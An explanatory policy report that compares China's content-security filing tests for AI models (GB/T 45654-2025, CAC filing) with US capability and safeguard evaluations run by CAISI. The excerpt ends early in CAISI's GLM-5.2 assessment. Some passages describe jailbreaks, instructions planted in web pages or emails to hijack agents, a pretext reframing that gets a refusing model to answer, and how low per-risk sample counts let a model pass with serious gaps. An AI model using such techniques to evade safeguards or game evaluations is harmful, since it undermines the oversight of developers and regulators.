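# Content Security and Catastrophic Risk in Chinese and US Government Testing of AI Models

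## Two meanings of AI safety testing

China and the United States both have government programmes for testing the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) models, the trained systems behind products such as chatbots. In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot or similar service to the public must first register it with the internet regulator. Registration involves testing the service's answers, including those about politics. In the United States, a small office in the Commerce Department tests whether models can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon.

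Whether US and Chinese government evaluators are testing the same thing is now a practical question. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. By November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

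### What a test can measure

In most model evaluations, testers pick a set of questions or tasks, run the model on them, score the results by a preset rule, and report a number. The number's meaning depends on what the testers wanted to find out.

In some tests, testers ask a model questions and check its answers for material that should not be there. The main Chinese test works this way and comes from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives the standard in English. The standard lists 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must contain none of them. The score does not reflect information the model has learned but leaves out of its answers.

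A capability evaluation tests the most a model can do. Testers set it a task, such as finding a flaw in software or working out the steps of a laboratory procedure, and see how far it gets. They usually reduce or switch off the filters that protect the public version, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Some tests also involve people and measure "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with the model's help than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for public comment until 22 February 2027, is the newest American guidance on the subject. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses the US evaluators, and "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

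A safeguard evaluation tests whether a model's protections can be bypassed. Testers send harmful requests to the version of the model that the public would use, with its protections in place. They often use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer something it would normally refuse. They may also plant instructions in a web page or an email that an AI agent will read while it works, to see whether an outsider could take control of it. Safeguard evaluation is separate from measuring capability, and a draft bill that the US House Science Committee (2026) prepared in June treats it that way. One clause would have the government evaluate security measures against jailbreaks and planted prompts, and another covers evaluations of the risks that models pose to national security.

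Suppose a tester asks a model how to make a nerve agent, and the model refuses. In a content test, the refusal counts as a good answer and the tester moves on. In a capability evaluation, the refusal doesn't show whether the model could have given working instructions, so the tester removes the filter and asks again. In a safeguard test, the tester keeps rewording the request to see how many attempts it takes before the model complies.

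The three results can differ widely for the same model. A very capable model with strict refusal training may do well on content and still be dangerous in the hands of anyone who can undo that training. Undoing it is often quite easy with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A weak model that knows no useful chemistry can fail a content test by repeating a slogan.

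The two kinds of testing overlap a little in practice. The Chinese standard also requires a bank of questions that a service must refuse, and testing a service with them is much like a simple safeguard evaluation, except that the questions cover different harms.

### The bodies that do the testing

China's central authority is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Companies must file a public generative AI service with the CAC before launch. A technical committee, TC260, writes the cybersecurity standards that companies follow when they file, including GB/T 45654-2025. The drafters of that standard came from state laboratories and universities, and from companies that the standard binds, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

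China also has a body that presents itself abroad as the counterpart of Western AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing institutions whose main function is to represent China in international discussions. When the paper was written, CnAISDA did not appear to be set up to test models itself, although several of its members did their own testing.

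The American evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and had changed its name again by November 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives its current mandate, but it published its evaluations of DeepSeek and other developers' models under the name CAISI, which is still more familiar. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements under which the centre examines models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

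ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It also says that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The draft guidance on uplift did come out about two weeks after the story, but it explains how to test and does not report results.

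The British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, tests advanced models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, sometimes jointly with CAISI. It too used to have "Safety" in its name.

The American evaluators therefore have no obvious Chinese counterpart. CnAISDA has the matching title but does not seem to test models, while the CAC can require tests but uses them mainly to control content. AI safety institutes around the world also differ in focus. Singer and colleagues point out that some concentrate on privacy, bias or harmful images and others on catastrophic risk, meaning very large-scale harm such as attacks on critical infrastructure or AI systems escaping human control.

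### One word for safety and security

Some of the difficulty comes from the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists usually try to keep the two apart, using "safety" roughly for problems of accidents and unexpected behaviour and "security" for threats from people who mean harm.

CSET's translators had to choose between "safety" and "security" when translating *anquan* in GB/T 45654-2025. The standard's own English title is "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service", but the translators used "safety" in the title and most of the text. They explain in a note that the standard mainly discusses how to prevent accidents or unforeseen problems, rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. They still could not use one English word throughout. The full Chinese title contains *anquan* twice, and CSET translates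 the first as part of "Cybersecurity" and the second as "Safety".

The translators' choice is defensible, but neither English word fits the contents very well. The list of risks opens with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. It later includes separatism, several kinds of discrimination, breaches of intellectual property and invasions of privacy. A chatbot can repeat a separatist slogan without an attack on the system or anything an engineer would call an accident. The regulator sees the harm as the words reaching the public. "Content security" better describes the aim of keeping illegal, politically forbidden or otherwise harmful material out of what a service publishes or generates. But the document also requires companies to inspect their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves), which is security in the plain English sense.

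Because *anquan* can refer to both catastrophic risk and the political security of the state, a Chinese official and an American one could both talk about AI *anquan*, even through good interpreters, and have different work in mind. In December 2024, 17 Chinese technology companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the English version rendered as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace took it as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers had come to similar views on guarding against catastrophic risk. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, objected that ten of the 17 had also contributed to the new content standards. It concluded that the pledge's terms probably meant what they mean in those standards, where the political security of the state comes first.

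English labels are not much more reliable. The American and British institutes have both dropped "Safety" from their names, but both still test whether models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### The object of an evaluation

To find out whether two tests are about the same thing, it is therefore better to ignore what their owners call them and ask four questions about each. The answers together make up the test's *object of evaluation*:

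- What harm do the testers fear?
- What quantity do they measure?
- What result counts as a pass, if any does?
- What decision depends on the result?

The Chinese content test covers 31 listed risks and measures the share of sampled answers free of them (the "qualified rate" in the standard). The pass mark is 90 percent, and the result supports the filing of the service with the CAC. CAISI's capability evaluations concern attacks and weapons, and they measure how much a model can do. The centre's mandate sets no pass mark and gives it no power to hold back a release, though its findings can inform the developer and the rest of the government.

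Two tests may agree on only one of the four. One evaluator might count how often a model refuses questions about Taiwan's political status, while another counts how often it refuses questions about growing a dangerous virus. Both report a refusal rate and could probably use the same software, but the harms are unrelated. Evaluators can also test for the same harm in different ways. Two may both worry about chemical weapons, but one counts refusals while the other measures whether a novice with the model's help gets further than a novice without it. A good score on the first test would be little help in predicting the result of the second.

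The pass mark also reflects the kind of harm a test is designed for. A threshold of 90 percent allows up to one bad answer in ten, which is tolerable if each bad answer does limited damage and the company can correct it later. The same rate would be unacceptable for working instructions to make a nerve agent, because a single answer might be enough for someone to make one. To cover this second kind of harm, a test designed for the first would need a different rule for what counts as failure, as well as questions about chemistry.

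The decision that test results inform determines who needs to take part in talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that US–China talks need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-through. Without them, an agreement between leaders produces only "a channel rather than a process". Evaluators whose results inform different decisions, or none, may have little to settle with each other even when their technical work is similar.

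Observers disagree about how similar the two governments' testing is. Some hold that China tests for political control of content while the US tests for dangerous capabilities, and that a shared vocabulary hides the difference. Others think catastrophic risk is already a shared concern, because Chinese experts, companies and officials have taken up many of the same worries about weapons and loss of control. A more modest view is that the two sides share methods, so their evaluators could exchange techniques for writing test questions, attempting jailbreaks and scoring answers without first agreeing on which harms matter.

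## How China tests what a model says before public release

The legal basis for China's content test is a short regulation that the CAC and six other central government bodies issued in July 2023, and which took effect on 15 August 2023. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, provides the text in English as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Interim Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A developer can therefore train a very capable model and keep it in-house, or sell it only abroad, without going through the test.

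### Who has to file, and how

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which roughly means services that could shape what people think or bring them together to act. The CAC had already used the phrase in its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts or videos a user sees. In practice, it covers nearly every chatbot or image generator open to the public, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers with direct experience of the process. Anecdotes from the industry suggest that regulators sometimes apply the phrase to products meant only for business customers.

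Companies usually file twice. The older procedure, algorithm filing, is largely a formality, and the 2022 rules allowed companies to complete it up to ten working days after launch. Generative AI filing is much harder because officials test the model before its public release. Article 17 mentions only algorithm filing, and Bit Wise found that officials had developed the tougher procedure in practice before any formal text set it out. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) still describe a "dual filing" requirement in *Cybersecurity 2026*, with companies submitting the algorithm filing to the central CAC and the generative AI filing to the provincial one.

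For the generative AI filing, a company submits a report on its own security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. It also creates test accounts for the provincial regulator. If officials are unhappy with the answers, the company adjusts the model and the officials try again, sometimes over several rounds. Some of Bit Wise's sources described provincial offices running their own tests, while others had seen them only forward the documents to Beijing. Practice may differ between provinces. Some lawyers also believed that the CAC had outsourced testing to other organisations.

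Observers disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many firms only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, argued that regulators had turned registration into something closer to a licence by withholding acceptance until the model satisfied them. The lawyers' accounts of testing before launch support Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots. Technically no company fails, because it can always change its model and try again, but it cannot launch until it satisfies the regulator. The CAC publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many applicants get stuck or give up.

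Companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice on filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had been registered with local regulators, a lighter procedure for products that call an already filed model directly. Both kinds of product must show users which model they run on and its filing or registration number.

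The system has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives totals of 302 filed services and 105 registered applications at the end of 2024. In September and October 2026, 133 services completed filing, more than half as many as in the whole of 2024. That is over two a day, so it is doubtful that officials test every model at length. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was already struggling to keep up and was considering limiting the thorough procedure to high-risk models. That August, the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce companies' costs.

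### From a technical document to a national standard

The Interim Measures do not specify how a company should show that its model's answers are acceptable. TC260 began drafting a national standard for this in June 2023. In the meantime, it published a stopgap technical document, TC260-003, which AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) dates to 29 February 2024. The document already contained the 31 risks, keyword library and question banks used in the final standard. The introduction to CSET's English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, notes that some of the risks, such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal information, are widely recognised abroad, while the guidelines on China's political system and history are specific to its censored internet.

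TC260-003 had no legal force, but it mattered because it was the only official document with any detail on the assessments that the Interim Measures require, and both regulators and companies used it, as Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, pointed out in *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. The newsletter described the general approach as content safety, "or ideological security".

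The draft national standard followed in May 2024. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) identifies two ways in which it was looser than TC260-003. The draft dropped a rule that barred companies from building public services on a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others adapt) unless its developer had filed it. That rule would have been a serious problem for start-ups using Llama, the open-weight model from the American company Meta. The draft also let companies decide how many violations would lead to a suspension, whereas TC260-003 required them to suspend service to anyone who entered illegal or harmful material three times in a row or five times in a day.

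A third deletion bears more directly on catastrophic risk. TC260-003 had advised developers to pay attention to longer-term dangers, including models that deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malware or help to make biological or chemical weapons. It gave no details and set no tests for these dangers. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* (Bit Wise) observed that the draft dropped the passage. The final list of risks has no equivalent. TC260 has since dealt with frontier risks in frameworks separate from the filing standard.

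The authorities issued the final text, GB/T 45654-2025, on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. It is much more detailed than the draft on matters such as keeping personal information and copyrighted work out of training data. CSET questions how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### The 31 risks

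The standard sorts its risks into five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" (8) | Inciting subversion of state power and the overthrow of the socialist system; endangering national security and interests or harming the national image; inciting separatism or undermining unity and stability; promoting terrorism or extremism; promoting ethnic hatred; promoting violence, obscenity or pornography; spreading false and harmful information; other content that the law prohibits | 50 |
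| Discrimination (9) | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination | 50 |
| Commercial violations (5) | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; using algorithms, data or platforms for monopoly or unfair competition; other commercial violations | 20 |
| Violations of personal rights (7) | Endangering someone's physical or mental health; using a person's likeness without permission; damaging a person's reputation; damaging a person's honour; invading privacy; misusing personal information; other violations | 20 |
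| Unreliability in sensitive services (2) | Gross inaccuracy; content that is not grossly wrong but is of no help to the user | 20 |

The last group applies to uses such as medical information, psychological counselling, financial information and critical infrastructure, where a wrong or useless answer can do more damage than usual.

The groups closely follow the five points of Article 4 of the Interim Measures, sometimes phrase by phrase. The drafters seem to have turned a list of legal duties into a checklist. This helps explain why the checklist does not mention help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive hacking, or loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

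The list includes terrorism and national security, and a tester could reasonably put a question about nerve agents under either, or under harm to a person's health or other prohibited content. But companies are not required to include such a question, and it fits these categories only loosely. The terrorism category, for example, covers the promotion of terrorism, which laboratory instructions alone do not do. Loss of control is even harder to fit into the list because it concerns what a system does over time, whereas these testers look at individual answers.

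### How the tests work

A company prepares by building a keyword library and three banks of questions. The library needs at least 10,000 words and phrases, and the company must update it at least once a week. It must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, but it doesn't have to cover the other risk groups. Companies use it to filter training data, check what users type and help score the model's answers. The company must update the question banks monthly, and they must cover every language the service supports and every type of content it produces.

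| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checking and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

For the main test, a company draws at least 1,000 questions at random from its bank of 2,000 or more, puts them to the model, and has people judge whether each answer contains any of the 31 risks. It then checks answers to at least 1,000 questions using keywords and classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories. At least 90 percent of the answers must pass each time.

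The standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, before any further processing. The qualified rate therefore measures the model without the filters that a chatbot company normally adds, so users of the finished service should see fewer bad answers than the rate suggests. A 90 percent pass mark is easier to understand given that keyword filters and human monitors catch some of the bad answers that the model still produces.

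The bank of questions to refuse covers only the 17 political and discrimination risks, with at least 20 questions on each. The main text tells companies to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or plainly invite illegal content, and answer everything else.

Without the third question bank, a cautious company could pass the other two tests with a model that refused to answer anything remotely political. This bank covers China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", people the state honours for having died for the country or the revolution. It also covers gender, age, occupation and health. It must include at least 20 questions on each topic. These are roughly the subjects on which a model is most likely to say something forbidden, so a cautious developer would most want to avoid them.

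The standard does not give a reason for choosing them, but the effect is fairly clear. A model has to give an acceptable account of a period of Chinese history to do well on both tests, because declining to discuss it counts against the 5 percent limit and discussing it in the wrong way loses marks in the main test. The government gets chatbots that people can use for ordinary questions about their own country, and that repeat an approved, or at least harmless, version of events.

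These tests can still miss some evasion. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* (2024) mentions companies that reject every question about Xi Jinping. A sample of 300 questions allows 15 refusals, so a model that did this could probably pass as long as the bank contained only a few questions about Xi.

### What the pass mark allows

The 90 percent pass mark applies to the whole sample. No single risk has its own pass mark, so a model can do very badly on one risk and still pass.

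Suppose a company's main question bank contains 2,000 questions, and 50 of them, the minimum, are about separatism. A random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of those. If the model gives a forbidden answer to all 25 and a clean answer to everything else, its qualified rate is 97.5 percent. Even if the sample included all 50 and the model gave a forbidden answer to each, the rate would be 95 percent. These figures are calculated from the text of the standard and are not results for any real model.

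The refusal test adds a little protection. If a risk has the minimum 20 questions in a bank of 500, about 12 of them will appear in a 300-question sample. A model that wrongly answered all 12 but refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 96 percent and pass. It would fail only if more than 15 of the 20 appeared in the sample, which happens about one time in 20.

The smaller groups carry even less weight. The seven risks to personal rights require only 140 questions in total, or about 70 in the sample, so a model that failed every one would score about 93 percent and still pass. But the eight political risks require at least 400 questions, so a model that failed all of those would score about 80 percent and would not pass. The test is therefore reasonably good at catching a model that fails on political content generally, but it can easily miss one with a single serious gap.

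A company could put a few questions about chemical weapons in the terrorism category, but the model could fail all of them with hardly any effect on its score.

### What regulators can add

The "T" in GB/T 45654-2025 marks it as a recommended Chinese standard rather than a mandatory one (plain "GB"), so companies may in principle choose not to follow it. The 90 percent requirement is in the main text. The list of risks is in an appendix labelled "for reference", as is the testing procedure, including the sample sizes and the two refusal rates. However, according to the introduction, the document supports filing and registration, and a company that ignored it would need another way to convince the CAC.

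Companies run these tests themselves. They could hire an outside agency, but industry insiders told Bit Wise in 2024 that almost none did. Self-testing makes cheating possible, and one anonymous technology worker in Beijing thought companies could train on forbidden data and hide it from regulators.

The regulator's own tests are therefore important, but they are the part of the system that outsiders know least about. Bit Wise found no official information on what they contain, although everyone interviewed agreed that they centred on content security. Officials may well expect more than the standard requires. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, has advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions for the main bank and to aim for a refusal rate of at least 97 percent, because provincial regulators often ask for higher scores.

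Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that gave larger numbers. The newspaper's sources said the CAC required companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether answers were safe. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The report predates the final national standard, and the figures may have changed since.

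A larger question bank does not necessarily make the test stricter. If a company expanded its bank from 2,000 questions to 20,000 but still had only 50 on separatism, a sample of 1,000 would contain two or three of them instead of 25. A larger share of questions on the relevant risk would make the test stricter, as would a rule allowing no bad answers to certain questions. Officials testing a model through their own accounts can apply such a rule whenever they like, and a company that wants to launch has little choice but to comply.

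The standard also does not call for red teaming, the deliberate attacks used in safeguard evaluations. Bit Wise made this point about the draft, and the final version still tests outputs by putting questions from a bank to the model and scoring the replies. Bit Wise gave the invented example of a model that refuses to answer a blunt question about the Tiananmen Square protests but discusses them when a user claims to be studying foreign misinformation. It argued that real Chinese chatbots were harder to fool, partly because many services close a conversation after a refusal. A separate Chinese standard on machine learning security covers adversarial attacks in more detail.

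### Duties beyond political content

Much of GB/T 45654-2025 concerns how a company builds and runs its service, and its most elaborate controls are on training data. Before collecting from a website, an open dataset or another source, a company must check a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning it contains any of the 29 risks in the first four groups, the company must not collect from that source. The company must check again after collection and then filter all the data before training. In the final assessment, people inspect at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that must be clean.

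These marks are stricter than the 90 percent for the model's own answers. Chinese industry analysts call this approach "safe in, safe out", on the theory that a model will not produce content it was not trained on. In an April 2024 article that Bit Wise quotes, Alibaba argued for fewer restrictions on training data, outside a few red lines such as national security and personal information, and more restrictions on what models produce.

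Companies also need people's consent before training on their personal information, and separate consent if the information is sensitive. They must put someone in charge of intellectual property and keep records of where their data came from. Several lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and protecting intellectual property were hard to enforce.

Some duties are closer to ordinary computer security. A company must regularly audit the software it builds on and inspect its models for backdoors. It can try to remove any backdoor it finds by further training or by "machine unlearning", which makes a model lose something it has learned. It must also monitor inputs to the model for planted instructions (injection attacks) and for attempts to steal data.

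An American evaluator would recognise these concerns, but the assessment method is different. To check defences against injection attacks, the assessor reads the company's detection plans and looks for monitoring logs. For backdoors, the assessor looks for a technical plan and inspection records. Neither procedure includes staging attacks and counting how many succeed, so a company with weak defences could pass if its paperwork is good.

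Separate rules protect minors. A service suitable for them must let guardians set limits, such as on time spent, and must not sell minors anything they are legally too young to buy. Other services must keep minors out. China tightened these protections in July 2026 with its first regulations on AI companions, which prohibit AI romantic partners and virtual relatives for minors, as Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reported. The latest batch of filings included one such human-like service.

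Adult users must also be able to stop a company from training on what they type, and the standard suggests that the setting take no more than four clicks to reach. A model that runs on a user's own device must screen its output with a keyword library on the device, keep safety logs and update its keywords when it goes online. The September and October filings included three such models. A company must repeat its safety assessment after any important update to a model.

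### Enforcement

App stores were among the first places where the rules had visible effects. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, quotes the operator as saying that the apps lacked the licences they needed to operate in China. The operator relied on earlier rules about "deep synthesis", a Chinese legal category that largely overlaps with generative AI. Article 20 of the Interim Measures also allows the CAC to have other authorities take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks Chinese law, and Western chatbots are blocked in China.

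Since then, local regulators have run campaigns that target missing registrations along with many other offences. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) describes one that targeted unregistered services, tools for undressing people in photographs, and unauthorised cloning of faces and voices. In under two months, the campaign led to the removal of more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents.

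Regulators have also punished individual services for what they generate. In December 2025 the internet regulator in Chongqing announced penalties against an AI platform whose chat function had produced prohibited material, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025). The operator had not set up the required content moderation system. In April 2026 the CAC acted against CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI for failing to label AI-generated content. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026) reported that the CAC cited the Interim Measures among other laws.

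A much larger national campaign began the same month, and failure to file or register a model was one of its main targets. In the first phase, officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to *中央网信办深入开展"清朗·整治AI应用乱象"专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. They also removed over six million pieces of illegal content and nine open-source datasets. The report gives no separate figure for unfiled models, so the 14,000 total is not a good guide to how often companies skip the test.

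The companies' own measures are more informative about what regulators now expect. Huawei added a check for filing to its app store reviews. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, built a model to catch users who reverse the meaning of a request over several turns of conversation, which a bank of single questions would miss. Xinhua also credits MiniMax, another developer, with detecting and blocking people who tried to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software. Offensive hacking is not among the 31 risks, but it does come up in the CAC's enforcement work. The report gives no measure of how well MiniMax's blocking works or how capable its models are at hacking.

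The cases in these reports involve missing registrations, missing labels, weak moderation and forbidden output. None involves a company that launched with a qualified rate below 90 percent. The CAC does not publish scores for the services it accepts. Researchers have scored models on Chinese content rules in separate studies, but those results cannot show what a company submitted when it filed. Officials disagree about how strict to be, and Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that some fear too much regulation would leave China behind in AI.

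## How the United States tests for dangerous capabilities

American companies don't have to register a model with the federal government before releasing it. CAISI sees unreleased American models because their developers agree to show them, and it usually downloads the open-weight Chinese models it tests.

### CAISI's mandate and agreements

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained about "censorship and regulations" at the time, according to *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (CDO Magazine, 2025), but the centre continued to test models. SSTI, an American group that follows technology policy, listed the centre's new tasks that month, and the current mandate repeats them almost word for word.

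Testing whether models can help with attacks and weapons is only one part of that mandate. NIST also has the centre compare American systems with those of "adversary" countries, follow the adoption of foreign AI, and look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. CAISI therefore tracks technological competition between countries as well as looking for dangers, and its reports mix the two. For example, its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro compares prices, and its work on Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, also covered political narratives.

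Five developers have agreements with the centre. Anthropic and OpenAI began theirs with the old institute in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) cites a spokesperson who described those agreements as "ongoing" under updated memoranda. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026.

Under the agreements, CAISI can test a model both before and after its release. According to NIST, developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and a group of government specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce gives regular feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can presumably use questions whose answers are secret.

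By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. NIST gave the total but did not list the evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell how many dealt with weapons or what the evaluators found.

The centre's position within the government is weak. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts how the White House removed the centre's new head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, reportedly in part because the administration was hostile to Anthropic. In May, the Commerce Department removed a section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

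### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It puts security agencies in charge of a new, classified kind of cyber testing. Three bodies share the lead: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They must consult several other offices, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST.

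The lead agencies must develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The agencies must also design a voluntary framework through which developers can find out whether a model is likely to qualify and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

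A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of people to consult.

The order's testing provisions cover only cyber capabilities. CAISI's mandate still includes biological and chemical weapons as well as cybersecurity. On paper, its cyber work differs from the NSA's mainly in that CAISI leads "unclassified" evaluations.

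The White House finished the voluntary framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, its metrics or a start date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Only participating companies will see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and it is unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. The NSA wants access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director would not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

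The arrangements may change again. In October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026), so its report would be due around the start of February 2027.

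### Whether CAISI still publishes its results

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described this as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees. Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about the Journal's report in *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the centre's public comparisons of Chinese and American models and asked the officials to let it publish "to the extent possible".

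CAISI nevertheless published two assessments that summer. Its report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is dated 8 July, but it cites Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so CAISI must have finished or revised it after that. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 23 July and updated the assessment on 12 August.

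The reported pause therefore either ended quickly or had exceptions. Both assessments cover Chinese models and reveal nothing about unreleased American ones. The pause may have exempted reports on Chinese models, but this is a guess.

By November, the centre seems to have stopped publishing results for particular models, as the Associated Press noted in its story on the centre. Its officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the version of the story in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). As of early December 2026, the centre appears to be publishing only methods for testing models. In October, the company Scale AI published a chemistry test that it had developed with the centre, and NIST's draft guidance on uplift followed on 24 November.

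### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of the method because it covers both capabilities and safeguards. Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. According to the assessment, it was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time.

CAISI downloaded Z.ai's model and ran it on its own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommended. It first reproduced two of the company's published scores to check for mistakes in the setup. It accessed the American models through their developers' cloud services.

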